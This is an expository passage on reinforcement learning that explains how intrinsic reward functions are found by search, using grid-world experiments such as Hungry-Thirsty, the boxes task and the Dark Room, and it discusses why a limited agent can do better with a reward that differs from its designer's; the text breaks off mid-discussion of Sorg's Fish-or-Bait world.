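# Learned and evolved intrinsic reward functions, and how an agent's internal reward can differ from its designer's

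## The designer's reward and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Usually the designer writes a reward that measures success at the task, and the agent learns from that same reward. In a smaller line of research, the designer keeps one measure for judging the agent, and an automated search finds a different reward for the agent to learn from.

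A toy problem shows why that might help. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a 6 by 6 grid world called the Hungry-Thirsty domain. Barriers divide the grid into four 3 by 3 rooms, with gaps to walk through. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random and fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 time steps. At each step the agent can eat, drink, or try to move north, south, east or west, though moves sometimes fail. Eating works only on the food square and drinking only on the water square. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step. After drinking, it is not thirsty, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

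The designer counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking water earns no reward. But an agent that stays on the food square soon becomes thirsty and can no longer eat, so its best strategy is to go back and forth between the food and water corners.

Suppose the agent learns from the designer's own count, 1 for a step without hunger and 0 for any other. Once thirsty, an inexperienced agent has to reach the water by chance, drink, get to the food before it becomes thirsty again, and eat. Until it completes this whole sequence, its reward gives no sign that drinking is useful. Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, and the probability of going five steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For opposite corners, at least ten moves apart, the probability is about 35%, even if the agent walks straight to the food.

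The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found depends on thirst as well as hunger. It gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it is thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 when it is neither. Drinking therefore immediately raises a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 a step. Agents that learned from this reward ate more over their lives than agents with any reward in the search that depended only on hunger. The bonus has to be small, because agents rewarded too strongly for relieving thirst drank enough but ate too little.

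The eating-only reward favours the right behaviour. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reuses the domain with runs of 200 steps, and describes the best behaviour under that reward as going to the water when thirsty and to the food when not. But many algorithms solve the problem faster and more easily when the reward also favours not being thirsty, or punishes time spent hungry.

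### States, policies and returns

The state is the information on which the agent bases its next action. In Hungry-Thirsty it has four parts: two coordinates, whether the agent is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

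$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a meal 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 times as much as a meal now.

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state. The Hungry-Thirsty agents learn a variant of this function with Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. The value of reaching food therefore spreads backwards through the table, from the food square to the squares that lead to it. The agent usually takes the action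 with the highest entry, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, which is typically a neural network. They run the policy, compute the return that followed each action, and slightly adjust the network's parameters to make actions with high returns more probable.

Neither kind of algorithm depends on where the rewards come from. The same procedure will train a different policy if the reward function changes.

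### Two rewards and two measures of success

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic rewards by their purpose. The extrinsic reward defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the agent. An intrinsic reward is meant to help the agent learn. The internal reward is the whole signal that the agent's learning algorithm optimises, whatever it consists of.

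That last term comes from Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They ask whether an artificial agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, a question they say researchers seldom raise. They call the usual assumption that the two coincide a "confound". They grant that the assumption is powerful and simple, and that dropping it complicates the design because someone must then find a separate reward for the agent. They argue for dropping it because real agents are limited.

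An agent's intrinsic reward can either replace the extrinsic reward or be added to it. In the 2020 work of Zheng and colleagues, the policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone. The extrinsic reward still affects the policy indirectly, because the network that computes the intrinsic reward takes the agent's history as input, including the extrinsic rewards received so far. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) instead trains the policy on the sum $r^{ex} + \lambda r^{in}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the intrinsic part. The weights tried in its Atari experiments ranged from 0.003 to 0.05. Adding the two rewards keeps the task reward in the signal, but the policy that is best for the sum may not be best for the task.

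In work modelled on evolution, fitness serves as the designer's measure. It scores an agent's entire history and can take any form. In Hungry-Thirsty it is the total number of steps without hunger. The discount factor is part of the agent's learning algorithm, not of fitness. The agent's objective therefore differs from the designer's even when its reward copies the designer's count, because the agent maximises a discounted sum while the designer gives a late step without hunger the same credit as an early one.

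The history covers a lifetime, the full span over which one agent learns. In Hungry-Thirsty, a lifetime is one continuous run. In other experiments, it consists of many episodes, each a separate attempt at the task. One of the 2020 experiments, in which the agent has to find an invisible goal, has 200 episodes per lifetime. Scoring the whole lifetime gives the agent credit for learning quickly as well as for ending up with a good policy.

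### Two loops

Finding an internal reward requires a search with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns a policy from its current internal reward. The outer loop changes that reward to increase fitness or extrinsic return.

In Hungry-Thirsty, the designer scores a candidate reward function by testing it in many random environments, each with its own placement of food and water. In each environment, an agent with no experience learns from the candidate reward for a lifetime, and the designer counts its steps without hunger. The average count is the candidate's score, and the optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score for that kind of agent. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a list. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the list with an evolutionary search over small programs in the same grid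 world. The 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues alternates between updating the policy to increase internal reward and updating the reward function to increase extrinsic return, one step at a time.

When each agent starts afresh, the outer and inner loops learn different facts. Water helps in every Hungry-Thirsty environment because thirst always prevents eating, and the outer loop can build that regularity into the reward. The water's location varies between environments, so a reward function that depends only on hunger and thirst cannot record it. Each agent has to learn the way to the water itself, and that knowledge is lost when its lifetime ends. Zheng and colleagues set up their 2020 experiments similarly, starting each lifetime with a random policy and carrying over only the reward function.

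The outer loop selects rewards by the behaviour they produce over an agent's lifetime, not by the goal the trained policy learns. That goal may match neither the designer's reward nor the agent's.

### Primary and secondary reward

The idea of a built-in reward that differs from reproductive success comes from the study of animals. In Hull's drive theory, an influential psychological account of motivation, bodily needs produce primary drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and whatever reduces a drive is a primary reward. Through learning, a neutral stimulus that regularly precedes a primary reward becomes a secondary reward.

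*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews evidence that curiosity fitted Hull's theory badly. Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces before they ate, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Two observations count against the possible Hullian explanation that exploring had become a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had much chance to connect exploring with the relief of any need. And a secondary reward fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

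Singh and colleagues class intrinsic reward as primary because, on their account, evolution made exploration and play rewarding for helping ancestors to reproduce, and animals have this reward from the start of life. In an artificial agent, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward.

Calling these reward functions "learned" can be confusing, because when the outer loop runs over many lifetimes, that loop does the learning and each agent begins life with its reward function already in place. The 2018 method's reward function is less like a built-in one, because it changes during the agent's only life. Even so, the method adjusts the function's parameters to increase the extrinsic return, whereas a value function is trained to predict reward.

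A value function and an intrinsic reward can both lead an agent to the water, so they can look the same in its behavior. Under the eating-only reward, the value of the water square rises once the agent has drunk and then eaten often enough, but the reward for being there stays at zero. Under the reward that depends on thirst, the agent is rewarded for its first drink. If the water moves to another corner, the old value estimates are wrong, but a reward for relieving thirst still applies.

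The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also used in different ways. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis place rewards on a continuum, where a reward is more extrinsic the more directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. They reject defining the terms by whether the reward comes from inside or outside the agent, because an animal generates all its reward signals internally, and even the signal for food depends on how full the animal is. The 2009 paper accordingly puts the Hungry-Thirsty result under "Emergent Extrinsic Reward for Water", presumably because thirst is an ordinary bodily need. Later usage classifies a reward by its purpose, which makes the thirst term intrinsic, because the designer gives no credit for drinking and the term is there to help the agent learn.

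### Curiosity bonuses, reward models and inferred rewards

Many agents receive an intrinsic reward that an expert designed in advance. Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s to reward an agent for improving its predictions, as an analogue of curiosity. The agent gets no reward for merely being correct, so it has no reason to linger over what it already predicts well. Other designs reward an agent for visiting rarely seen states or encountering events it predicted badly. Zheng and colleagues object in the 2020 paper that such hand-designed rewards often fit the task poorly and don't account for how the particular agent learns. An outer loop can address both problems because it scores a reward by what agents achieve after learning from it.

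An intrinsic reward function can be partly written by hand and partly found by search. In a foraging experiment, Singh and colleagues wrote a novelty feature that rewards the agent for actions it has not taken recently, and left the outer-loop search to find how much weight the feature should get.

Researchers also learn rewards from human judgements, but for a different purpose. Mathewson (2024) surveys the methods in *The Reward Problem*. People may give feedback while an agent acts, or state which behaviour they prefer. Because their responses are noisy and inconsistent, researchers often fit a model that smooths them into a usable reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations, which contain states and actions but no rewards, to find a reward function that could have produced the behaviour. An agent can then train on that reward function.

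Both methods are meant to recover what people want, so the reward they learn stands in for the extrinsic reward. A reward model is wrong if it ranks two behaviours differently from the people it models, but an intrinsic reward does not have to agree with the designer. The best Hungry-Thirsty reward function gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, although the designer values the two states equally. It was selected only for how much its agents ate. A project could also use both kinds of learning, with a reward model in the designer's role and an outer loop that searches for an intrinsic reward that helps agents score well under the reward model.

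## What makes a reward function optimal for an agent

An intrinsic reward does not have to agree with the designer's measure, so Singh and colleagues judge the reward by the fitness that agents achieve when they learn from it. They present the general form of this idea in their 2010 paper.

### The definition

For an agent $A$, Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[\,F(h)\,\big]$$

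In this definition, $A(r_A)$ is the agent when it learns from the reward function $r_A$. Over a lifetime in environment $E$, the agent produces a history $h$, the full record of what it observed and did, and the fitness function $F$ assigns that history a number. The inner expectation averages over chance events within a lifetime, such as failed moves and random exploratory actions. The outer expectation averages over environments, which occur with the probabilities in $P$. The optimal reward function is the candidate in the set $R_A$ with the highest average fitness.

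The letter $A$ covers the learning algorithm, the way the agent represents its situation, and every parameter setting. Changing any of these makes a different agent, which may have a different optimal reward. The agent must be able to compute each candidate reward in $R_A$ from its own history, and the set must include a reward that copies fitness. The environments can be almost anything. In the 2009 version, the agent's observation had to contain everything relevant to what happens next. The 2010 version drops that requirement and lets the reward depend on the agent's whole past.

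*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives an earlier, related definition. It also scores whole histories with a function outside the agent and averages the scores over a probability distribution of environments. An agent may contain a copy of that function but does not need one. The 1995 paper uses the average to score the agent's entire program, whereas Singh and colleagues hold the rest of the program fixed and vary only the reward.

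### Why the optimum cannot do worse than fitness itself

The reward that copies fitness is called the fitness-based reward, $r_F$. Its sum over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of children, for example, $r_F$ can be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Write $J(r)$ for the expected fitness of the agent when it learns from $r$. Because $r_F$ is one of the candidates,

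$$J(r_A^{*}) = \max_{r \in R_A} J(r) \;\ge\; J(r_F)$$

This follows from the definition of a maximum, provided the candidate set includes $r_F$, and doesn't depend on any facts about learning. It gives no reason to expect a gap between the best reward and $r_F$. An agent that behaved perfectly under $r_F$ from its first step would gain nothing from another reward, so any gap has to come from some limit on the agent. Experiments are needed to determine whether a gap exists and how large it is.

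In practice, a search can only approximate the optimum in the formula, because it tries a finite list of candidates and estimates each one's expected fitness from a sample of agent lifetimes. Singh and colleagues concede that finding the true optimum is usually intractable. They keep the word "optimal" but say their arguments require only reward functions that do better than others.

### Searching every candidate on a list

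Both papers score each reward function by the average fitness of inexperienced agents in many random environments. They repeat the test for a coarse range of learning rates and exploration rates and keep each function's best average, so the search chooses the reward function and these two parameters together. The fitness-based reward therefore cannot score lower merely because the agent's settings were tuned for a different reward.

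In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, where the agent must drink before it can eat but only eating counts toward fitness, the 2009 search covered 3,240 reward functions. Each assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues compare three classes. A "simple" fitness-based reward gives a positive number for a step without hunger and 0 for any other. A general fitness-based reward gives one number for a step without hunger and a lower number for any other. The third class has no restriction.

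The simple fitness-based rewards did very poorly, even though subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy in this never-ending task unchanged. The probable reason is that the agent's starting values are all within 0.001 of zero. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the values of tried actions fall below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent keeps trying new ones. If a hungry step gives 0, tried and untried actions look alike, and the agent depends on random moves until it first eats. Two reward functions can therefore have the same best policy but lead the agent to eat very different amounts, and the definition ranks them by how much the agent eats.

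Some rewards that took account of thirst did better still. Singh and colleagues plotted the highest fitness any candidate reached at each size of thirst penalty, the amount by which a hungry agent's reward drops when the agent is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty. Fitness had a narrow peak at 0.04, the penalty in the best reward function. Most ways of rewarding the agent for drinking led to lower fitness than not rewarding drinking at all.

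### Boxes: a reward for opening things

The boxes experiment, which appears in both papers, uses the same 6 by 6 grid and the same Q-learning agent. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and their positions vary between environments. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent must eat during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and a closed box always contains food. Fitness is the number of meals.

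Singh and colleagues ran two conditions. In the constant condition, food is available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can gain fitness in that half. They compare the step condition to a childhood in which an animal can play but cannot yet gain fitness. They searched 54,000 reward functions that depend on hunger and the state of the two boxes, and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. The table gives the best reward function of each kind.

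| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed | one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
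| Hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function rewards opening a box, which has no fitness value in itself. In the constant condition, a hungry agent's reward rises from −0.02 to 0.1 when it opens one of two closed boxes. If the other box is already open, the reward rises from −0.05 to 0.2, roughly twice the gain. A meal with both boxes open gives more than twice the reward of a meal with one closed, although the designer counts the two meals equally.

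The agents learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which is usually quicker than waiting for an open box to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close. Four of the six placements put the boxes in neighbouring corners, at least five moves apart, and the other two put them at least ten apart, so the average trip is at least 6.7 moves. Singh and colleagues report that the average trip takes less than ten steps even with failed moves. Agents with the best fitness-based reward instead mostly stayed near one box until it closed.

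In the step condition, the extra reward lets the agent learn about the boxes during the half without food. Under the fitness-based reward, every step of that half gives −0.01, so the agent has no reason to prefer a box to a bare square. When food appears, it still has to learn that opening a box leads to food, and its rate of eating climbs slowly. Under the best reward function, the agent has already learned where the boxes are and how to open them, so it eats at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appears.

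Some other reward functions in the search led agents to keep both boxes open even more often. These agents ate less because they did not take the time to eat from the boxes they opened. This was not a failure under their own reward functions, which rewarded opening boxes. Only the outer loop, which counted meals, could reject those reward functions.

Singh and colleagues built the setting to make this result possible. They chose the closing probability so that moving between boxes would work better than waiting, and they picked the list of reward values after trying various rewards in the same domain. The experiment shows that a search can find a reward for play, but not how often play would help in environments that weren't designed to favor it.

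### Foraging: a reward for doing what one has not done lately

The second 2010 experiment uses a different kind of agent. The world is a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors separated by walls. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

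The agent learns a model of the world by counting how often each action in each observed situation led to each next situation, and treating those frequencies as probabilities. At every step, it computes the best policy for the model. The model's one error is the assumption that the current observation is all the agent needs to know, when the agent could also use the places it has recently visited to work out where the worm cannot be.

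This error traps the fitness-based agent in the first corridor where it finds food. At first the model predicts no reward anywhere, so all actions tie and the agent wanders at random until it eats a worm. The model then records food at the end of that corridor and predicts that food may be there again. But the next worm always appears in a different corridor, and none can return to this one until the agent has eaten in another. Each visit that finds no worm lowers the estimate for this corridor but never to zero, while the estimate for the others is exactly zero, so the agent stays where it is. Over 200 sampled environments, it ate an average of 1.086 worms per lifetime.

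The candidate rewards combine two features:

$$r_A(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\Big)$$

The first feature, $\phi_F$, is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. In the second, $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in situation $s$, so the feature is 0 for an immediate repetition and approaches 1 for an action it has not taken there for a long time. Only the ratio and signs of the two weights affect this agent's behaviour, so the search only had to cover directions of the weight vector.

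The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, and the agent with these weights ate 408.7 worms on average. An agent with both weights at zero, which acts at random, ate 60.5. This sevenfold difference is the better guide to what the novelty term adds, which is that the agent tours the corridors systematically instead of wandering. Singh and colleagues stress the improvement over the fitness-based reward, a factor of about 380, but an agent with that reward hardly functions.

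The agent gets a reward of 0.989 × ½, or about 0.49, for repeating an action it last took two steps ago, more than three times the 0.147 it gets for eating. It would seem from the reward function alone to care mostly about variety and only slightly about food. The weight on food still matters, because without it the agent would eat a worm only when eating happened to be something it had not done recently.

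Even with the best reward function, this agent forages much less well than one with memory could. If the corridors join only along the left-hand column, as the layout implies, an agent that remembered where the worm could not be would need about 7.7 moves on average to find the next one, plus a step to eat it, and would eat roughly 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The agent with the best weights ate about a third as many. "Optimal" here means the best reward function that can be made by weighting two features, for a planner that cannot remember where it has been.

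In both experiments the reward function contains knowledge about how to succeed. This breaks a well-known rule from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which says the reward should communicate "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Singh and colleagues still think the rule is good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals and never finish the task, but they argue that an extensive search can find the exceptions. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their example agents.

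### Optimal for which agent, and in which environments

The boxes table is evidence that the best reward function depends on the environment. The two conditions use the same agent and grid and differ mainly in when food arrives, but their best reward functions differ in five of seven entries. A hungry agent gets a positive reward for a half-open box in one condition and only a smaller penalty in the other.

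To test how the choice of agent affects which reward functions work best, Booth and colleagues returned to Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 reward functions. They trained Q-learning agents with three discount factors and two learning rates, and also compared Q-learning with three algorithms based on neural networks. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings, and some reward functions that did well in one setting did badly in another, even though the task was the same. They call such a reward function overfit to its learner, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

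People who design rewards by hand run into the same problem. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function, which amounts to running the outer loop by hand. When the researchers asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty, 68% produced a reward that was overfit to the algorithm and settings they chose. One remedy, which Booth and colleagues adopt, is to define an optimal reward as the one that does best on average over a distribution of learning contexts, each of which combines an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward chosen that way should work better when the learner changes, but it may be worse for any particular learner.

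Noise in the search is a separate problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for intrinsic rewards in small grid-world tasks that involve keys and doors. Each candidate reward gives the agent four artificial needs, which it relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Relieving a need adds to the task reward. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES to try 120 candidates, concentrating later ones around the best earlier ones. Each candidate's score was the agent's average success rate during training, over three runs on each of two tasks.

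The best evolutionary candidate scored 0.707 in the search but 0.587 when Metoyer retrained agents on it, with ten new runs per task. All three evolutionary finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, which reversed the ranking of the two groups. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which would explain the falls. Metoyer notes that this would not by itself explain the rises, and he tested no explanation for them. The winner of a search with only a few runs per candidate may not be the best reward function, even on the tasks it was chosen for.

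Metoyer then tested the chosen evolutionary reward outside those tasks. On a task that was not in the search, agents with this reward had an average success rate of 0.457, against 0.004 for agents with the task reward alone. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and the right door did better, at 0.768. He then added an action that relieves all four needs at once to one of the original tasks. The success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, while agents trained on the task reward alone had reached 0.286 in separate runs. The inequality $J(r_A^{*}) \ge J(r_F)$ holds only for averages over $P$, so a searched reward can do worse than the designer's own reward once the environment includes something the search did not.

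Scoring a reward function by training agents on it also takes a lot of computation. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that requires no training. A person ranks several behaviours, and the score measures how well that ranking agrees with the returns the reward function assigns to them. In a study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, and access to the score raised their rate of picking ones that produced good policies by 41%. But the score is meant to ignore potential-based shaping, an added reward equal to a change in some function of the state, which leaves the best policy unchanged but can speed up learning. Two rewards that differ only in this way get the same score, but one can still be better under the optimal reward definition, which counts everything the agent does while it learns.

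### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ in kind

Singh and colleagues see their experiments as support for the continuum described earlier, on which intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in how directly they relate to fitness. In their view, both arise from the same process, which makes an activity rewarding to the extent that finding it rewarding raises fitness. Sex is more directly tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

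The experiments support the part of the claim about a common origin. One search method, with one criterion, produced rewards for eating, drinking, opening boxes and varying one's actions, and the resulting functions don't label any of these as intrinsic. In the step condition of the boxes experiment, a hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. A hungry agent in Hungry-Thirsty gets the same two values, −0.01 when it is not thirsty and −0.05 when it is. The match is probably a coincidence due to the coarse lists of values searched, but it illustrates that the values don't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, since the 2009 paper calls the reward for drinking extrinsic and the one for opening boxes intrinsic.

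Those labels fit poorly with the proposed scale. An agent that opens a full box can eat on the next step, while an agent that drinks has to walk at least five squares to the food and arrive before it is thirsty again. If directness means closeness to a meal, opening a box is more extrinsic than drinking. But in the empty half of the step condition, opening a box can come thousands of steps before the first meal. Singh and colleagues never say how to measure directness, whether by time, by the number of causes between act and result, or by the strength of the correlation. The continuum is plausible, but no experiment could contradict it without such a measure.

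Even in their own framework, a written fitness function sharply separates events that add to fitness from events that do not. In all three experiments, eating adds to fitness, while drinking and opening boxes do not. The claim of a continuum is more persuasive for animals, because nobody has written down their fitness function and even eating only predicts reproductive success. In an engineered system, the designer's measure is explicit, so a reward that departs from it can be identified exactly.

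Psychologists usually say that an intrinsically motivated person does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and an extrinsically motivated person does it for some further result. Their distinction concerns why an individual acts, whereas the continuum concerns why evolution or a search made the act rewarding. These reasons can differ. The boxes agent is rewarded for a half-open box whether or not there is food inside, so in the psychologists' sense it opens boxes for their own sake, but the search kept that reward only because it led to more meals.

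Singh and colleagues explain why typical intrinsic rewards, such as novelty and surprise, so often depend on the agent's own history. An optimal reward function can use only what stays the same across environments. The layout of the world varies, but every agent carries its memory and way of learning into each environment. In the foraging experiment, the worms appeared in a different sequence in every life, while the record of recent actions was always available, and the search gave that record most of the weight.

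## Why a limited agent can do better with a different reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function both to specify what the designer wants and to give the agent a signal for learning or planning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that a function that specifies the designer's goal well may be a poor signal for the agent.

His example is a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing express that aim exactly, but the program gets no signal until the game ends. A reward for taking the opponent's queen gives it feedback sooner, although the designer doesn't care about queens. This extra reward helps a program that searches only a few moves ahead, because it has no other way to tell most moves apart. A program that could search every line of play to the end would gain nothing from it, and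 might give up a win to take a queen.

### Bounded and unbounded agents

Sorg makes the argument general by comparing the best agents that a designer could build with and without limits. An agent is a rule that assigns action probabilities to every possible history. An unbounded designer could pick any such rule, while a real designer has to pick one that the available computer can run. The designer's measure then ranks the best agents as follows:

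$$J(\text{bounded, designer's reward}) \;\le\; J(\text{bounded, best reward}) \;\le\; J(\text{unbounded})$$

The first inequality restates the earlier result about optimal reward functions, and the second holds because the unbounded designer can pick any rule. An unbounded agent needs only the designer's reward, since the best possible rule gets the highest possible return. This follows almost directly from the definition of "unbounded", though Sorg and colleagues called it a conjecture in 2010. Slow learning is also a bound, because the best possible learner would make better use of the same experience.

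The claim that the first inequality is often strict needs evidence. Sorg admits that it isn't obvious, because an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will usually be bad at maximising other rewards. But the new reward only has to lead to behaviour that scores better on the designer's measure, even if the agent maximises the new reward badly.

### A planner that ignores slips

In a constructed example, an agent can reach a goal by two routes. The task reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step, and −50 for a fall, which ends the attempt. The short route has 4 steps along a cliff edge, and the long route has 6 steps on safe ground. The agent falls on 10% of its steps along the cliff, but it always plans as if every step will succeed.

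The planner rates the short route at 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one at 10 − 6 = 4, so it takes the short one. The probability of getting past the cliff is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The agent takes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, steps on average, because a fall cuts the trip short. The true value of the short route is therefore

$$10(0.656) - 50(0.344) - 3.44 \approx -14.1$$

The designer's reward gives a fall the correct penalty, but this doesn't affect the planner's route because the planner never predicts a fall. It would choose the same route even if the penalty were 5,000. A penalty can change the planner's behaviour only if it applies to something the planner does predict, such as walking beside the cliff.

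With an internal penalty of 1 for each cliff-side step, the planner values the short route at 2 and takes the long one, which is worth 4 to the designer. Its estimate for the short route is still about 16 too high, but it now ranks the two routes correctly. A planner whose model included the slips would have chosen the long route even without the penalty.

Any penalty above 0.5 per step works on this map. If the long route had 12 steps instead of 6, its value would be −2, and the penalty would have to exceed 2. The right penalty therefore depends on the agent's alternatives as well as its error. If the agent later stops slipping, the short route is worth 6, and the agent earns 2 less per trip if the penalty still sends it the long way.

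Sorg finds a similar argument about people in Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), who ask why human preferences have features that look irrational. For example, many people still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless. By Sorg's account, Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by people's limited ability to process information. People are imperfect at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and testing a guess can be fatal, so evolution compensated with a general fear of snakes. Like the cliff penalty, this fear is a response to something people can easily recognise before harm occurs, and it also keeps them away from harmless snakes.

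### Agents with bad models

Sorg and colleagues tested the argument on agents with several kinds of limits. The experiment closest to the cliff example uses a small grid world called the Dark Room. A worm appears in the top-right or bottom-right corner, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears in the other corner. The designer scores the agent by the number of worms it eats. A dark room in the middle covers two squares that the agent cannot tell apart. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

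The agent learns a model of the world and plans as far ahead as it needs to. In its model, the dark room is a single place, and a step from there sometimes leads out at the top and sometimes at the bottom. Under the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will eventually come out on the other side.

The candidate rewards give weights to three features: eating, how rarely the agent has tried an action, and how badly the model has been predicting, measured by a running average of its errors. Errors caused by random movement average out to roughly zero when the model has the right probabilities, but not when it is systematically wrong.

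The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely tried actions and −0.963 for bad predictions. The negative weight penalised the agent for going where its model predicted badly, so it took the long way around the room. The small bonus for rarely tried actions matters because every model starts out wrong, and without the bonus the agent might avoid the experience it needs to improve its model.

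Sorg and colleagues then moved the same agent to Windy World, where a fan blows it away from the worm. On the fan's square, the agent's moves fail 95% of the time. In the agent's model, the worm's location has no effect on the agent's movement, so under the designer's reward it tries to push through the wind. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Dark Room | Windy World |
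|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, 0.05, −1) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward found by search also worked well in the other world, presumably because it refers to the agent's prediction errors rather than to a particular place. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary. They designed each world with a single trouble spot that the agent could walk around. The penalty would be less useful if the only path to food went through the dark room. An agent that remembered how it entered the Dark Room could probably beat the result in the last row by walking straight through.

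### Agents short of foresight or time

Another experiment varies how many steps ahead the agent can plan. It uses the corridors of the foraging experiment described earlier, but the agent can always see the worm. When the worm is farther away than the agent can plan, every action looks equally good under the designer's reward, so the agent moves at random. A reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range.

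The reward found by search made no difference at depth 0, where the agent does not plan and acts randomly under any reward, or from depth 8 upwards, where the agent can plan all the way to the worm from any square. At the depths in between, the reward helped considerably, and at some of them the agent did at least as well as one that used the designer's reward and planned two steps further. The benefit disappeared once the agent could plan far enough, which is good evidence that the reward was compensating for limited planning.

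When an agent has limited time to learn, the best reward function for it can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, worms are in one corner of a 6 by 6 grid and fish in another. A fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04. The agent can eat worms where it finds them, but to eat a fish it must first carry an uneaten worm to the fish. A Q-learning agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

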